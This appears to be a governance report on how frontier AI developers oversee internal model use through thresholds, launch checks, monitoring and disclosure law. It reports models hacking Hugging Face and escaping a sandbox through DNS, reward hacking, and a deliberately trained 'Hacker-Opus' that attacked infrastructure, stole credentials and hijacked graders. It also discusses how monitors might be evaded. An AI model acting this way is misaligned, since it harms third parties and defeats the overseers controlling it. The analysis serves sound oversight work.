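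Section 6 of the framework assigns responsibility for risk management to two companies, OpenAI OpCo LLC for complying with California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the EU's code of practice. The Irish company's board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. The section gives no individual's name or job title, and refers readers to an appendix of the *Preparedness Framework* for more on deployment decisions. Job titles such as Head of Preparedness and General Counsel appear only in the section on updating the framework. The framework therefore shows who may propose amendments to it but not who may stop a model's internal use, which fits Carlucci and colleagues' finding that several safety duties have no publicly named holder.

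The framework applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and "in some cases" internally, for risks that result from circumventing oversight. OpenAI does not say which cases. The wording would cover an agent that deliberately evaded its monitor, but probably not one that broke a scorer by mistake, even if the next checkpoint then trained on the faulty scorer.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before deployment and security controls during development for models that reach its High capability threshold. At the Critical threshold, it also requires safeguards against severe harm during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) ​classified Astra as Critical because of its cyber capabilities, the first time OpenAI had placed a model at that level.

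OpenAI announced on 18 August that it is rewriting this framework, as The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports. It does not appear to have published a new version by early December. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team behind the assessments, while OpenAI says the team remains.

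### Anthropic's policy and its Risk Reports

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research centre.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, no longer makes this promise unconditionally. Anthropic's reason is that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still commits to delaying development in some situations, for instance if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

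Anthropic's policy has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. The third covers automated research, and Anthropic would consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress had doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation. The fourth covers misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate ability to act on their own and conceal what they are doing. Anthropic calls these "capability or usage" thresholds, and the fourth depends on both capability and usage.

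The main record is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It covers the ways a catastrophe might happen, the evidence about each model, the safeguards and the remaining risk. It also explains whether the benefits justify that risk. Internal experts draft it and other staff criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment can go ahead. They send their decision to the board and to the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can request an outside review. The board and the Trust must also approve the report if the case for continuing depends heavily on other developers posing similar risks anyway.

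This makes responsibility much clearer than at OpenAI. But the chief executive is approving the work of the company he runs, so it lacks the separation between owner and approver that a register needs.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy, appeared in February and assessed the company's activities as a whole, including models it ran only internally. A collection of workflow records would not provide that overall judgement. Publishing the reasoning also let outsiders challenge it. METR, which also saw non-public material, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low.

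The second report appeared on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July. In it, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report also disclosed the filter gap described in that article's title. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the report also discussed "Model 2", an internal-only model that Anthropic considers somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. The Trust had not requested an outside review.

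### Google DeepMind's capability levels

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. It uses Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without extra safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. These levels cover misuse, machine learning research and misalignment.

The April version added Tracked Capability Levels, which call for a proportionate assessment once a risk is significant but not yet critical. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, it also raised the security standard for misuse risks, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, reports that the new lower levels cover weapons of mass destruction and misalignment.

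Google DeepMind (2025) describes a broad assessment that ends with an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, an internal governance body must approve a documented safety case before Google can deploy a model broadly. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For the advanced levels of machine learning research, Google DeepMind has extended its approach to "large-scale internal deployments", according to a passage reproduced on the site AI for Less Suffering.

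The results are still organised by model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers the dangers of one model and compares it with both sets of levels. Darth Sahara (2026) reports in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* that 90 specialists who assess Gemini's risks were to move in September from DeepMind to the division that handles public policy and government relations. The move separates them somewhat from the people who build the models, but their new division has its own interest in how governments see those models.

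| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Not named in the *Frontier Governance Framework* | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal governance body |
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group, sometimes outside experts | Internal experts and reviewers, usually outside experts too | Outside parties where appropriate |
| Main record | Written justification and model report | Risk Report every three to six months | Safety case |
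| Internal use | "In some cases"; safeguards throughout development at the Critical level | Models for large-scale autonomous research, and others that add significant risk | Large-scale use at advanced levels of machine learning research |

### The argument from capability

The best reason to govern by model capability is that severe harm depends on what the model can do. A weak agent with access to everything can delete files and ruin training runs, as a faulty script can, but it cannot plan a long attack and hide it. A strong agent may be dangerous even with few permissions. OpenAI describes a model at its Critical cyber threshold as able, with the right tools and access, to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. If a register lists such a model as having no internet access, the entry records what the engineers intended, which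 may differ from what the model can reach. Someone who steals the weights also gets all of the model's abilities, whichever workflow the weights came from.

A company's experts also have limited time. Suppose its most senior reviewers have 400 hours a year for approvals. If they review four company-wide reports, they can spend 100 hours on each, enough to question the testers and ask for more experiments. If they review the 1,200 annual renewals in the imaginary register with 300 classes of workflow, they have 20 minutes for each. They would mostly be checking that the forms were complete, and could approve a dangerous project because its form looked like all the others.

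A register can send routine entries to junior approvers, which removes much of this burden. But somebody still has to recognise the dangerous entries, often from a description written by an owner who wants approval. Testing the model gives the company evidence that doesn't depend on the owner's description.

A company-level decision can also stop a great deal of work at once. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. A significant number of research workloads involving Astra or cyber capabilities also stayed paused until they could meet a tougher security standard. Individual project owners, each with a deadline, probably would not have produced the same result. However, a decision about a model's capability takes effect only if someone can find the work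 that uses the model, and OpenAI had to know which workloads used Astra before it could pause them.

The argument also depends on how well capability can be measured. In the autumn, OpenAI's leaders proposed requiring companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set capability limit. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI favours basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Those gains could matter a lot for an agent that has to plan an experiment.

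Anthropic has had similar trouble. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated research, and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It revised its definition of that threshold in April and July. By August its best task-based tests had saturated, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), so they no longer measured differences in capability between strong models.

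thezvi expects a developer to change its threshold, or find a way around it, if a model technically crosses the line but seems harmless. The same post also predicts that developers will act on an obvious danger that their rules happen to miss. If that is right, a threshold is less a fixed line than an occasion for senior people to use their judgement. Their judgement may still be better than 1,200 hurried approvals, but it is harder for anyone else to check.

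### One model with two sets of permissions

Capability thresholds work least well when one model does very different jobs. The hypothetical checkpoint described earlier served both as a chat assistant and as an agent with write access to the training code. Suppose its developer uses OpenAI's tiers and places it in Tier 1 for loss of control, and senior staff accept the remaining risk and record their reasons.

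Those reasons probably hold for the chat assistant, since a person makes every change to the code. They may not hold for the agent, because a Tier 1 model can break a scorer overnight even though it isn't highly skilled at deception.

If the senior staff based their decision on the widest permissions that any workflow might need, the chat assistant would have controls it doesn't need, and people would soon ask for exceptions. A decision based on typical use would understate the risk from the agent. A better choice would be to attach a condition, for example that no agent may change a scorer without human review. But the developer then needs a list of workflows and their permissions to find out which agents can change scorers.

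Anthropic's fourth threshold deals with this better because it includes access and reliance. In the February Risk Report's two illustrative cases, Anthropic would consider catastrophic sabotage very unlikely if models could not reliably do complex technical tasks and people were heavily involved in reviewing their work, and highly plausible if models routinely did significant technical work with very little oversight. These cases differ in the models' ability as well as in supervision, whereas the chat assistant and the agent differ only in permissions and supervision.

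Anthropic gives one risk rating for the whole company, and that rating can be low even when a workflow is badly supervised. thezvi's account of the August report lists a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources, which can happen without any model crossing a capability threshold.

### Tests with the safeguards off

Capability policies depend on tests that can be dangerous. Testers need a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests before anyone knows which capability tier the model belongs in. The riskiest run may therefore take place before senior staff make the decision that is supposed to govern it. A policy on internal deployment may not cover the test, because a test is arguably not a deployment.

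In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had caused a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released. All had been made less likely to refuse cyber tasks because staff were testing them internally. OpenAI said it would take the matter to its Safety Advisory Group and its Safety and Security Committee after completing its own review.

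A supporter of thresholds could reply that the company should rate each model provisionally before testing it. OpenAI already treats some models as over a threshold when it cannot rule out that they are. If it did this from the first checkpoint, using the previous model's results as a guide, testers would have to contain the new model as if it were dangerous. This seems right, and a register alone would not be enough, because an approver needs some estimate of the model's abilities to decide how strong the containment must be.

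Even with a provisional rating, someone has to decide who may turn off the refusals for a particular test and for how long. Anthropic's February report includes a separate alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals, which shows that a company can analyze such a version as a separate model. But that analysis will not prevent another team from later using the version for convenience.

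### Separate assessments for internal use

Developers could answer much of this criticism by assessing internal use separately, without approving every workflow. All three companies have started making such assessments, though their triggers differ. OpenAI's trigger depends on the type of risk in its newer framework and on the Critical threshold in its older one. Google DeepMind's depends on how advanced the model is at machine learning research and how widely the company uses it.

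Anthropic has the most detailed rule. Its Risk Reports must cover an internal model if it could pose misalignment or automated-research risks significantly beyond those in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any model that the company deploys internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of these kinds than any model it has publicly analysed. The reports cover models that no customer will use, such as Model 2. But the 30 days start when Anthropic makes its determination about a model already in internal use, so it can publish the analysis after the agents have started work.

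These rules mostly require assessments of new and stronger models. They would probably not require a fresh assessment if a team gave an older checkpoint write access to the training code, although that might be the more dangerous change.

An internal assessment would be more useful if it capped what any workflow could do with a particular model. In the invented case of R-15, the research model that could get around restrictions, senior staff might have limited every job to two hours until someone had retuned the monitor. The limit would have applied to all teams immediately, including those whose approvers knew less about the model than Moreau did. Owners and approvers could then have chosen tighter permissions for each workflow. Senior staff would focus on the model's capability and leave the details to people who know the work.

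Anthropic's current policy also includes a plan for an "eyes on everything" state. The company intends to keep central logs of all critical AI development activities and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models. Such logs could reveal an unreported workflow, but they would show whether anyone had approved it only if the software that started the work also recorded the approval.

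## The case for building approval into the training systems

A developer can also build approval checks into the software that starts training jobs and agents. The argument for this is that a rule is effective only if the software refuses to run work that breaks it. Otherwise, agents can exceed the permissions in their register entry, and a hurried team can skip a review that company policy requires.

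The approach suits agents, which start jobs at all hours and much faster than people can read requests. No developer appears to have published a complete design. But Anthropic rebuilt part of its training system this way in April 2026, after its reviewers fell behind, and OpenAI has added several similar controls since the Hugging Face breach in July.

### How a launch check works

A developer's computers already run a scheduler, the software that queues jobs and assigns them to chips. A launch check would make the scheduler reject any job that lacks an approved specification. The following design is illustrative and uses ordinary security techniques.

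The owner writes the specification, a file that lists the exact checkpoint, datasets, RL environments, permissions and network connections the job needs. The approver digitally signs its fingerprint, a short code that software calculates from the file's contents. If anyone later changes even one character of the specification, the fingerprint no longer matches and the signature fails.

When the job reaches the scheduler, the software checks that the approval is genuine and current, and that the owner and approver are different people. It then compares the job with the specification. For record B, the invented post-training workflow, the comparisons might look like this.

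| Check | What the software compares | Invented reason for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Fingerprints of the weights | The job loads R-13 as the grader, but the approver agreed to R-12 |
| Data | Fingerprints of the datasets and RL environments | Someone edited a scorer after approval |
| Permissions | Requested access and approved access | The job asks to apply changes to scorers, but may only propose them |
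| Network | Requested connections and approved connections | The job wants to download software from a public website |

If everything matches, the software issues the job's temporary credentials, opens only the listed connections and starts the job. Otherwise it refuses and logs the reason. A job that runs for days has to renew its credentials, and the software can repeat the check each time.

The data check would catch the agent's overnight change to a scorer. The scheduler would block the next training run, and the owner would learn of the change before any checkpoint was trained with the new scorer. But the software can detect only that the scorer has changed, so someone still has to judge whether the new one is any good. A developer with thousands of environments has to do that quickly.

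### Anthropic's month-long freeze

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a post of 31 August, describes how the company fell behind with this work.

Anthropic noticed only late in training that Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to reward hack, and since then it has been building tools to monitor what its models learn in RL. The tools began as a handful of classifiers, programs that each flag a particular kind of behaviour, and grew into an automated review of every environment before and during training.

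Models still learned to cheat, and in February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of RL training on Mythos Preview. The model had learned from environments that mentioned a reviewer to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, and it had started doing so even on tasks that didn't mention one. It was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the model learned these behaviors and changed the environments.

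By spring, staff were producing environments faster than the review system could vet them. A person had to rule on each flagged environment, and staff could not filter and fix reward hacks and misconfigurations as quickly as they appeared.

Anthropic also found that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Monitors read this reasoning for signs that the model intends to cheat. If training rewards or penalises the reasoning, the model may learn to hide what it is doing. Anthropic traced the error to several misconfigurations in the software behind its training environments, where messy code had accumulated.

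OpenAI had a similar accident when automatic graders in some of its RL training read the chain of thought. OpenAI's analysis offered evidence that the accident had not made the models harder to monitor, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, mostly agreed with the analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. An automatic check is well suited to this kind of fault because whether a grader receives the chain of thought is a yes-or-no fact about the software, which takes no judgement to establish.

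In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production RL environments for roughly a month, though it does not say that training stopped. The teams responsible for environment quality and monitoring rebuilt the underlying software. Rewards and environments must now follow an agreed specification, which includes technical measures to make accidental training on the chain of thought less likely.

Meanwhile, Anthropic asked the environments' owners to test and fix them. The central teams could enforce a common format, but the person who built a programming task is more likely to know what a correct solution looks like. During the freeze, the company flagged more than 10% of its production environments because they rewarded cheating, contained tasks that did not work or were misconfigured. It also rebuilt its review process, and each flagged environment had to be repaired and recertified before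 it could return to training.

Human judgement remained a weak point. Reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed flags from the automated monitors as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The monitors missed other flawed environments. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag and expects to work more closely with owners to make the monitors more precise.

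A modest error rate matters at this scale. If 10% of record B's 1,800 environments are flawed, the monitors flag all of those, and reviewers wrongly dismiss one in ten of these flags, then reviewers will have dismissed the flags on 18 flawed environments.

Flawed environments that stay in training = 1,800 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 18

A launch check would let all 18 through, because each would have a valid certificate. The developer could set the software to require a second reviewer before anyone dismisses a flag. If the second reviewer made mistakes at the same rate as the first, and independently, about two would get through. But two people looking at the same confusing environment may well make the same mistake.

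Anthropic paused training of unreleased models in higher-risk environments for several weeks after the summer's incidents. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that the company said it needed the time to deploy real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes, the isolated computing environments where models work. Most RL had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments were still awaiting a manual review and others an updated classifier. Anthropic was therefore approving environments individually, in finer detail than a workflow register would require.

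### What flawed environments can teach a model

Anthropic suspects that its quality control prevented more severe incidents, and that gaps in it contributed to the ones that occurred. Its researchers tested this by leaving the control out. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same class as Opus, Anthropic's line of large models, on 80 production environments where either monitors had caught a model cheating during a real training run or quality reviewers had found that a model could cheat.

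The researchers called the result Hacker-Opus and tested it in simulations that drew on the summer's incidents. In one, they told the model that it had real internet access and that nothing outside the evaluation was a permitted target. It attacked another organisation's infrastructure even after describing that infrastructure as real. In another, it attacked the service that supplied its software packages, stole credentials for the computing cluster and moved around the cluster. It then tried to fetch the answer key through Hugging Face and to hijack the grader.

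In a third simulation, Hacker-Opus found notes from an earlier agent that had considered uploading a malicious dataset to Hugging Face but stopped for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus confirmed that the site appeared real and attacked it anyway. Elsewhere, it was willing to tamper with its own reward function and to give advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader.

The researchers ran the same cyber simulations on the checkpoint from before the reward-hacking training and on several of Anthropic's public models. The earlier checkpoint never made an unauthorised attack, and Anthropic reports that none of the comparison models misbehaved to the same degree. This is fairly good evidence that the extra training caused the change. The public models are a rough control for RL on better environments, although they differ from Hacker-Opus in other ways.

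However, the attacks were simulated. Another language model generated the result of every tool call, so the experiment cannot show how Hacker-Opus would behave on a working network. All 80 environments were also known to be hackable, so the results do not show what effect 18 bad environments among 1,800 would have. Qi and colleagues call their conclusion tentative and describe reward hacking as a plausible risk factor for the recent incidents. Anthropic does not think it was the only cause. The company also has an interest in finding that its own spring clean-up helped.

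The most useful finding for approval is that Hacker-Opus appeared aligned in evaluations that had no clear grader or no way to earn a high reward by misbehaving. The researchers found no evidence of self-preservation, research sabotage or attempts to gain reward beyond the current task, and warn that ordinary behavioural tests could easily miss the problem. A capability threshold would probably miss it too, since the training changed how the model tended to act. If tests of a finished checkpoint can miss this much, it makes sense to stop a bad environment before training starts.

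### OpenAI's pauses and restarts

OpenAI first relied on people to stop work and later automated more of the process. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026), OpenAI said it had paused access to an internal model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that existing tests did not cover. It restored limited access after adding new evaluations and monitoring of whole sessions.

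The Hugging Face breach led to a much wider stop. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff soon restored a limited, more secure way to execute code, then examined each workload to decide whether it could resume. This may be the closest public example of a frontier developer approving its work one workflow at a time. OpenAI does not say whether software would have blocked a team that restarted a workload without permission.

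On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused the model's development that day, and a White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it would delay the release.

The two-week RL pause that OpenAI announced on 18 August covered its latest models intended for deployment. Staff used the time to harden and attack their own research environments and to extend monitoring. While the largest planned run was on hold, they used smaller runs to gather evidence about the model's behaviour. They moved safety and alignment work to the more secure environments first. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting its new safety and security requirements in place, but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold.

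Just over three weeks later, training stopped again. On 20 September, a research model in training exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and gained limited internet access. The August requirements had evidently left at least one route to the internet open. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

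InfoCom reports that by December OpenAI was describing its pause as a competitive disadvantage it had accepted without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. Anthropic had also delayed pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks, but said it decided this independently of any security incidents.

### Safety cases before training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally these would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability can bring unexpected complexity.

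*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties such arguments to a system's deployment, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already suggested using them to inform decisions about internal deployment. OpenAI's proposal would use them earlier, while the model is still being trained. An argument at that stage is harder to make because it has to cover a model whose behaviour will change during the run.

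Several senior people would review the safety case, and each could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist as examples. The executives in charge of the run would be accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews.

These provisions give the run something close to an owner and several approvers. But heads of research and research vice-presidents appear in both roles, so one of the reviewers might be judging a run they are responsible for. This makes the separate vetoes for the head of safety and the chief scientist very important. If three reviewers each had an even chance of spotting a serious flaw, and their mistakes were independent, all three would miss it one time in eight. In practice they would all read an argument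 prepared by the same team, so they would probably all miss it more often than that.

Under the proposal, agents and people would also both review training datasets, and graders would penalise models that try to exploit their environments, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Automated graders would not see the chain of thought. Developers would track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set limits beyond which a run could not proceed. They would store agents' transcripts in a form that nobody can edit. IT之家 adds that staff should be able to easily find every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading, so that they can undo the effects. The cross-references between records A and B serve the same purpose.

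Software can block a run from continuing until the safety case is complete and every reviewer has signed it, but it cannot check whether the argument is convincing. The guidelines also cover only RL training, so they would not apply to a research agent that staff use inside the company. OpenAI has a separate control for that stage, at least for Astra, which had to pass a mandatory alignment evaluation before broader internal deployment.

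### Closing the network by default

Default settings determine what happens when people forget something. If a cluster allows all outbound connections by default, one that someone forgot to block stays open and nobody notices. If the cluster blocks them by default, a job fails when it needs a connection that nobody remembered to allow, and its owner asks for access.

Anthropic has set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, as part of a security effort that started in early April. The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work for this effort, and each reassigned team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its previous work. Anthropic also reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data, and required internal services to verify each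 other's identity before communicating. In August it was building another control, which would work much like a launch check, to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than its new standard.

OpenAI has gone further with training. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes an "offline world" for training and evaluation. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says the responsible approach with current safeguards is to train frontier models without live internet access. Sandboxes limit a model's privileges, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and network barriers cut the whole cluster off from the internet.

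An offline model may still need software packages and web pages, so the developer has to supply copies through internal services. The model could use those services to get out of its offline environment. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend attacking every service that a model could access during training, including the internet cache, to test whether it is secure.

The restrictions loosen once staff start using a model for practical work. IT之家 reports that OpenAI employees may then connect it to more of the internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. At this stage, OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment, system-level controls and monitoring. Agents that do autonomous model research need many of the same connections, so a default setting helps less with them. Someone has to decide what each workflow requires.

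### Stopping work that has already started

A job can pass every check at launch and still go wrong an hour later. The developers' systems for stopping such a job differ in which decisions they leave to people.

| Control | What triggers it | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifier for evaluations | An attempt to probe or escape the test environment, or unexpected internet access | Software blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person |
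| OpenAI's August alert rule | A likely breach of a critical security boundary | Staff have 30 minutes to establish a false positive, or they are expected to pause the activity |
| OpenAI's September proposal | Nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time | Software pauses the run |
| OpenAI's "Control Room" | A stop command | Software stops further model output within 35 seconds |

*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes OpenAI's August rule as an automatic pause. In its post, OpenAI says only that the teams are "expected to pause" the activity. OpenAI also aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system surfaces a concern. If staff then use their full 30 minutes, an agent could keep working for an hour after detection even if everyone follows the procedure.

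The automatic pause in the September guidelines would help when nobody responds. As IT之家 describes it, the trigger is a missing acknowledgement, so the pause might not start if someone acknowledges the alert and then takes an hour to investigate. The Control Room acts much faster because it works from the infrastructure that runs the models, and individual research projects do not have to build their own shutdown mechanism. But its 35 seconds are counted from when the command arrives, so they do not include the time someone takes to decide to send it.

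Monitoring also has to cover the job. Before August, OpenAI focused its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier RL runs, and did not cover all training and other model use that involved tools. In its new system, classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text) and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI required this monitoring for all tool-using RL training and evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for all use of Astra with tools. By November, OpenAI said it monitored frontier models in most deployment settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools. Outside reviews have found gaps in developers' monitoring coverage.

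OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it covers. A developer under commercial pressure therefore has a reason to exempt some jobs.

Monitoring a model during RL may change what it learns. If the classifier ends a task whenever it detects an escape attempt, the model loses its chance of a reward, so training may favour attempts that the classifier does not detect. Anthropic says it modified its RL classifier to avoid encouraging this.

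### Who owns the rules

Automatic checks enforce whatever policy people give them. If the rules let any sandbox reach an internal chat service, the scheduler will approve that connection for every job that requests it. A badly written rule can therefore affect every job on the cluster, whereas a careless approver endangers one workflow at a time. Someone has to own the rules and keep them current, and this is one of the duties for which Carlucci and colleagues could find no publicly named holder.

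For larger decisions, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has the Safety Advisory Group recommend safeguards, the company's leadership approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee provide oversight. The company's November post requires a safety review before a model advances from research to internal deployment, and again before release, but says only that the advisory group "may" review the resulting decisions. Neither document names the person who decides which services a training sandbox may reach.

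The launch rules are part of the training infrastructure, so changes to them belong in the register as sensitive work. Agents now write much of that infrastructure's code, and an agent that could edit the scheduler could relax its own limits. Anthropic automatically reviews changes to infrastructure code before they take effect. Developers should probably also require two people to approve changes to the launch rules.

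Engineers will also want a way around the check. If it blocks an expensive run overnight because of a harmless mismatch, somebody has to be able to override it. The override could require a second person and expire after a few hours, and the owner of the rules should look at how often people use it. Frequent overrides could mean that the rule is badly written or that staff have stopped taking it seriously.

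Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan in September that serious preventative controls "still seem to be missing" across the industry. OpenAI has since addressed some of that criticism with its offline training environment. But a scheduler can block only the jobs submitted to it, and work on a researcher's own machine or another organisation's computers may never pass through it. Anthropic admits that its spring security effort missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

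## How much of the record outsiders should see

If only a developer's staff could read its workflow register, they could still use it to find the owner of a faulty scorer, but outsiders would have only the company's word that the entries are true. Kwon and Casper point out that internal use generates none of the user reports, press coverage and independent research that a product on the market does. They compare this with nuclear plants, where inspectors work on site and see monitoring data in real time.

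There are also reasonable arguments for secrecy. A competitor who read Record A, the invented record for autonomous model research, would learn what the developer is trying to make cheaper and how many agents it has assigned to the work. An attacker would learn what the agents can access and who can switch them off. Most of the dispute is about which fields to show and to whom.

### What the laws reach

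California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The framework must also explain how they review their safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of internal-use risk.

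These duties leave a lot to the company. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that developers must comply with the plan they publish, but that the law sets no minimum standard for it. Kwon and Casper add that the law doesn't define "extensively" or specify which changes to a system require an update between reports. The state receives summaries without the underlying test data, and no independent party has to verify them.

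New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has nearly the same text on internal use as California's law and also makes the periodic summaries confidential. In a January 2026 comparison, Kwon and Casper found that New York required developers to report incidents within 72 hours but lacked California's whistleblower protections. Those protections matter for a register because an employee may be the only person who knows that a workflow is missing from it.

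The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring developers to disclose their workflows. Under Measure 7.1, a developer that has signed the code must tell the European AI Office how it has used and expects to use a model, including in the "development, oversight, and/or evaluation" of other models. Measure 7.2 requires a detailed justification for accepting the remaining systemic risk, and Measure 7.3 requires a description of all security mitigations. Commitment 8 covers who is responsible for systemic risk within the company.

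According to Kwon and Casper, the detailed model report is due when a model goes on the market. For a system that stays inside the company, the main document is the developer's general safety and security framework. The report's timing is a weakness because a checkpoint could help train its successor for months before the AI Office learned about it under Measure 7.1.

It is also unsettled whether the EU's AI Act, which the code helps developers comply with, applies to internal use at all. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) argues that it does. The Act covers companies that put an AI system into service, which could include a developer using its own system in the EU. It may even cover a system running abroad if staff in the EU use its output. The main exception is for systems that a company develops and deploys solely for scientific research.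 Apollo Research reads this exception as excluding research aimed at a product. On that reading, the exception would probably not cover record A's agents, because the developer wants their training settings for its next product model.

None of these rules requires a workflow register. The table sets the fields of a workflow record against the provisions on internal use.

| Field | SB 53 and RAISE | EU code of practice |
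|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Only within a general account of internal-use risk | Partly, through the model's use in developing, overseeing or evaluating others |
| Model and checkpoint | The frontier model, not each checkpoint | The model, not each checkpoint |
| Permissions | Only if the developer mentions them when describing risk | Only where they bear on security or insider threats |
| Safeguards | In outline | All security mitigations |
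| Owner, approver, who may stop the work | How the company reviews safeguards before extensive internal use | Responsibility for systemic risk across the company |
| Datasets, suppliers, expiry | Not for each workflow | Not for each workflow |

A regulator who read all of these documents might know that a developer runs research agents and monitors them, but would not know that Moreau had approved 200 of them for 90 days or that their output went to record B.

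### Four categories of disclosure

Charnock and colleagues try to specify what the laws leave open. They sort the information that developers should disclose about internal models into four categories. For each category, they acknowledge some risks and suggest remedies.

| Category | Examples | Risks they concede | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on AI research benchmarks; share of internal computing that internal models use | Reveals research strategy; may push rivals to speed up | Delay publication; give normalised figures; report details confidentially |
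| Usage | Kinds of task; how long models run without human direction | Reveals proprietary methods; attracts criticism | Describe uses generally in public and in detail to trusted outsiders |
| Safety mitigations | Monitors in place; attempts to fool them | Shows attackers the weak points | Redact public documents; transfer the rest securely |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; number and seniority of staff with access | Exposes poor practice; discourages honest self-examination | Keep outside reviews confidential |

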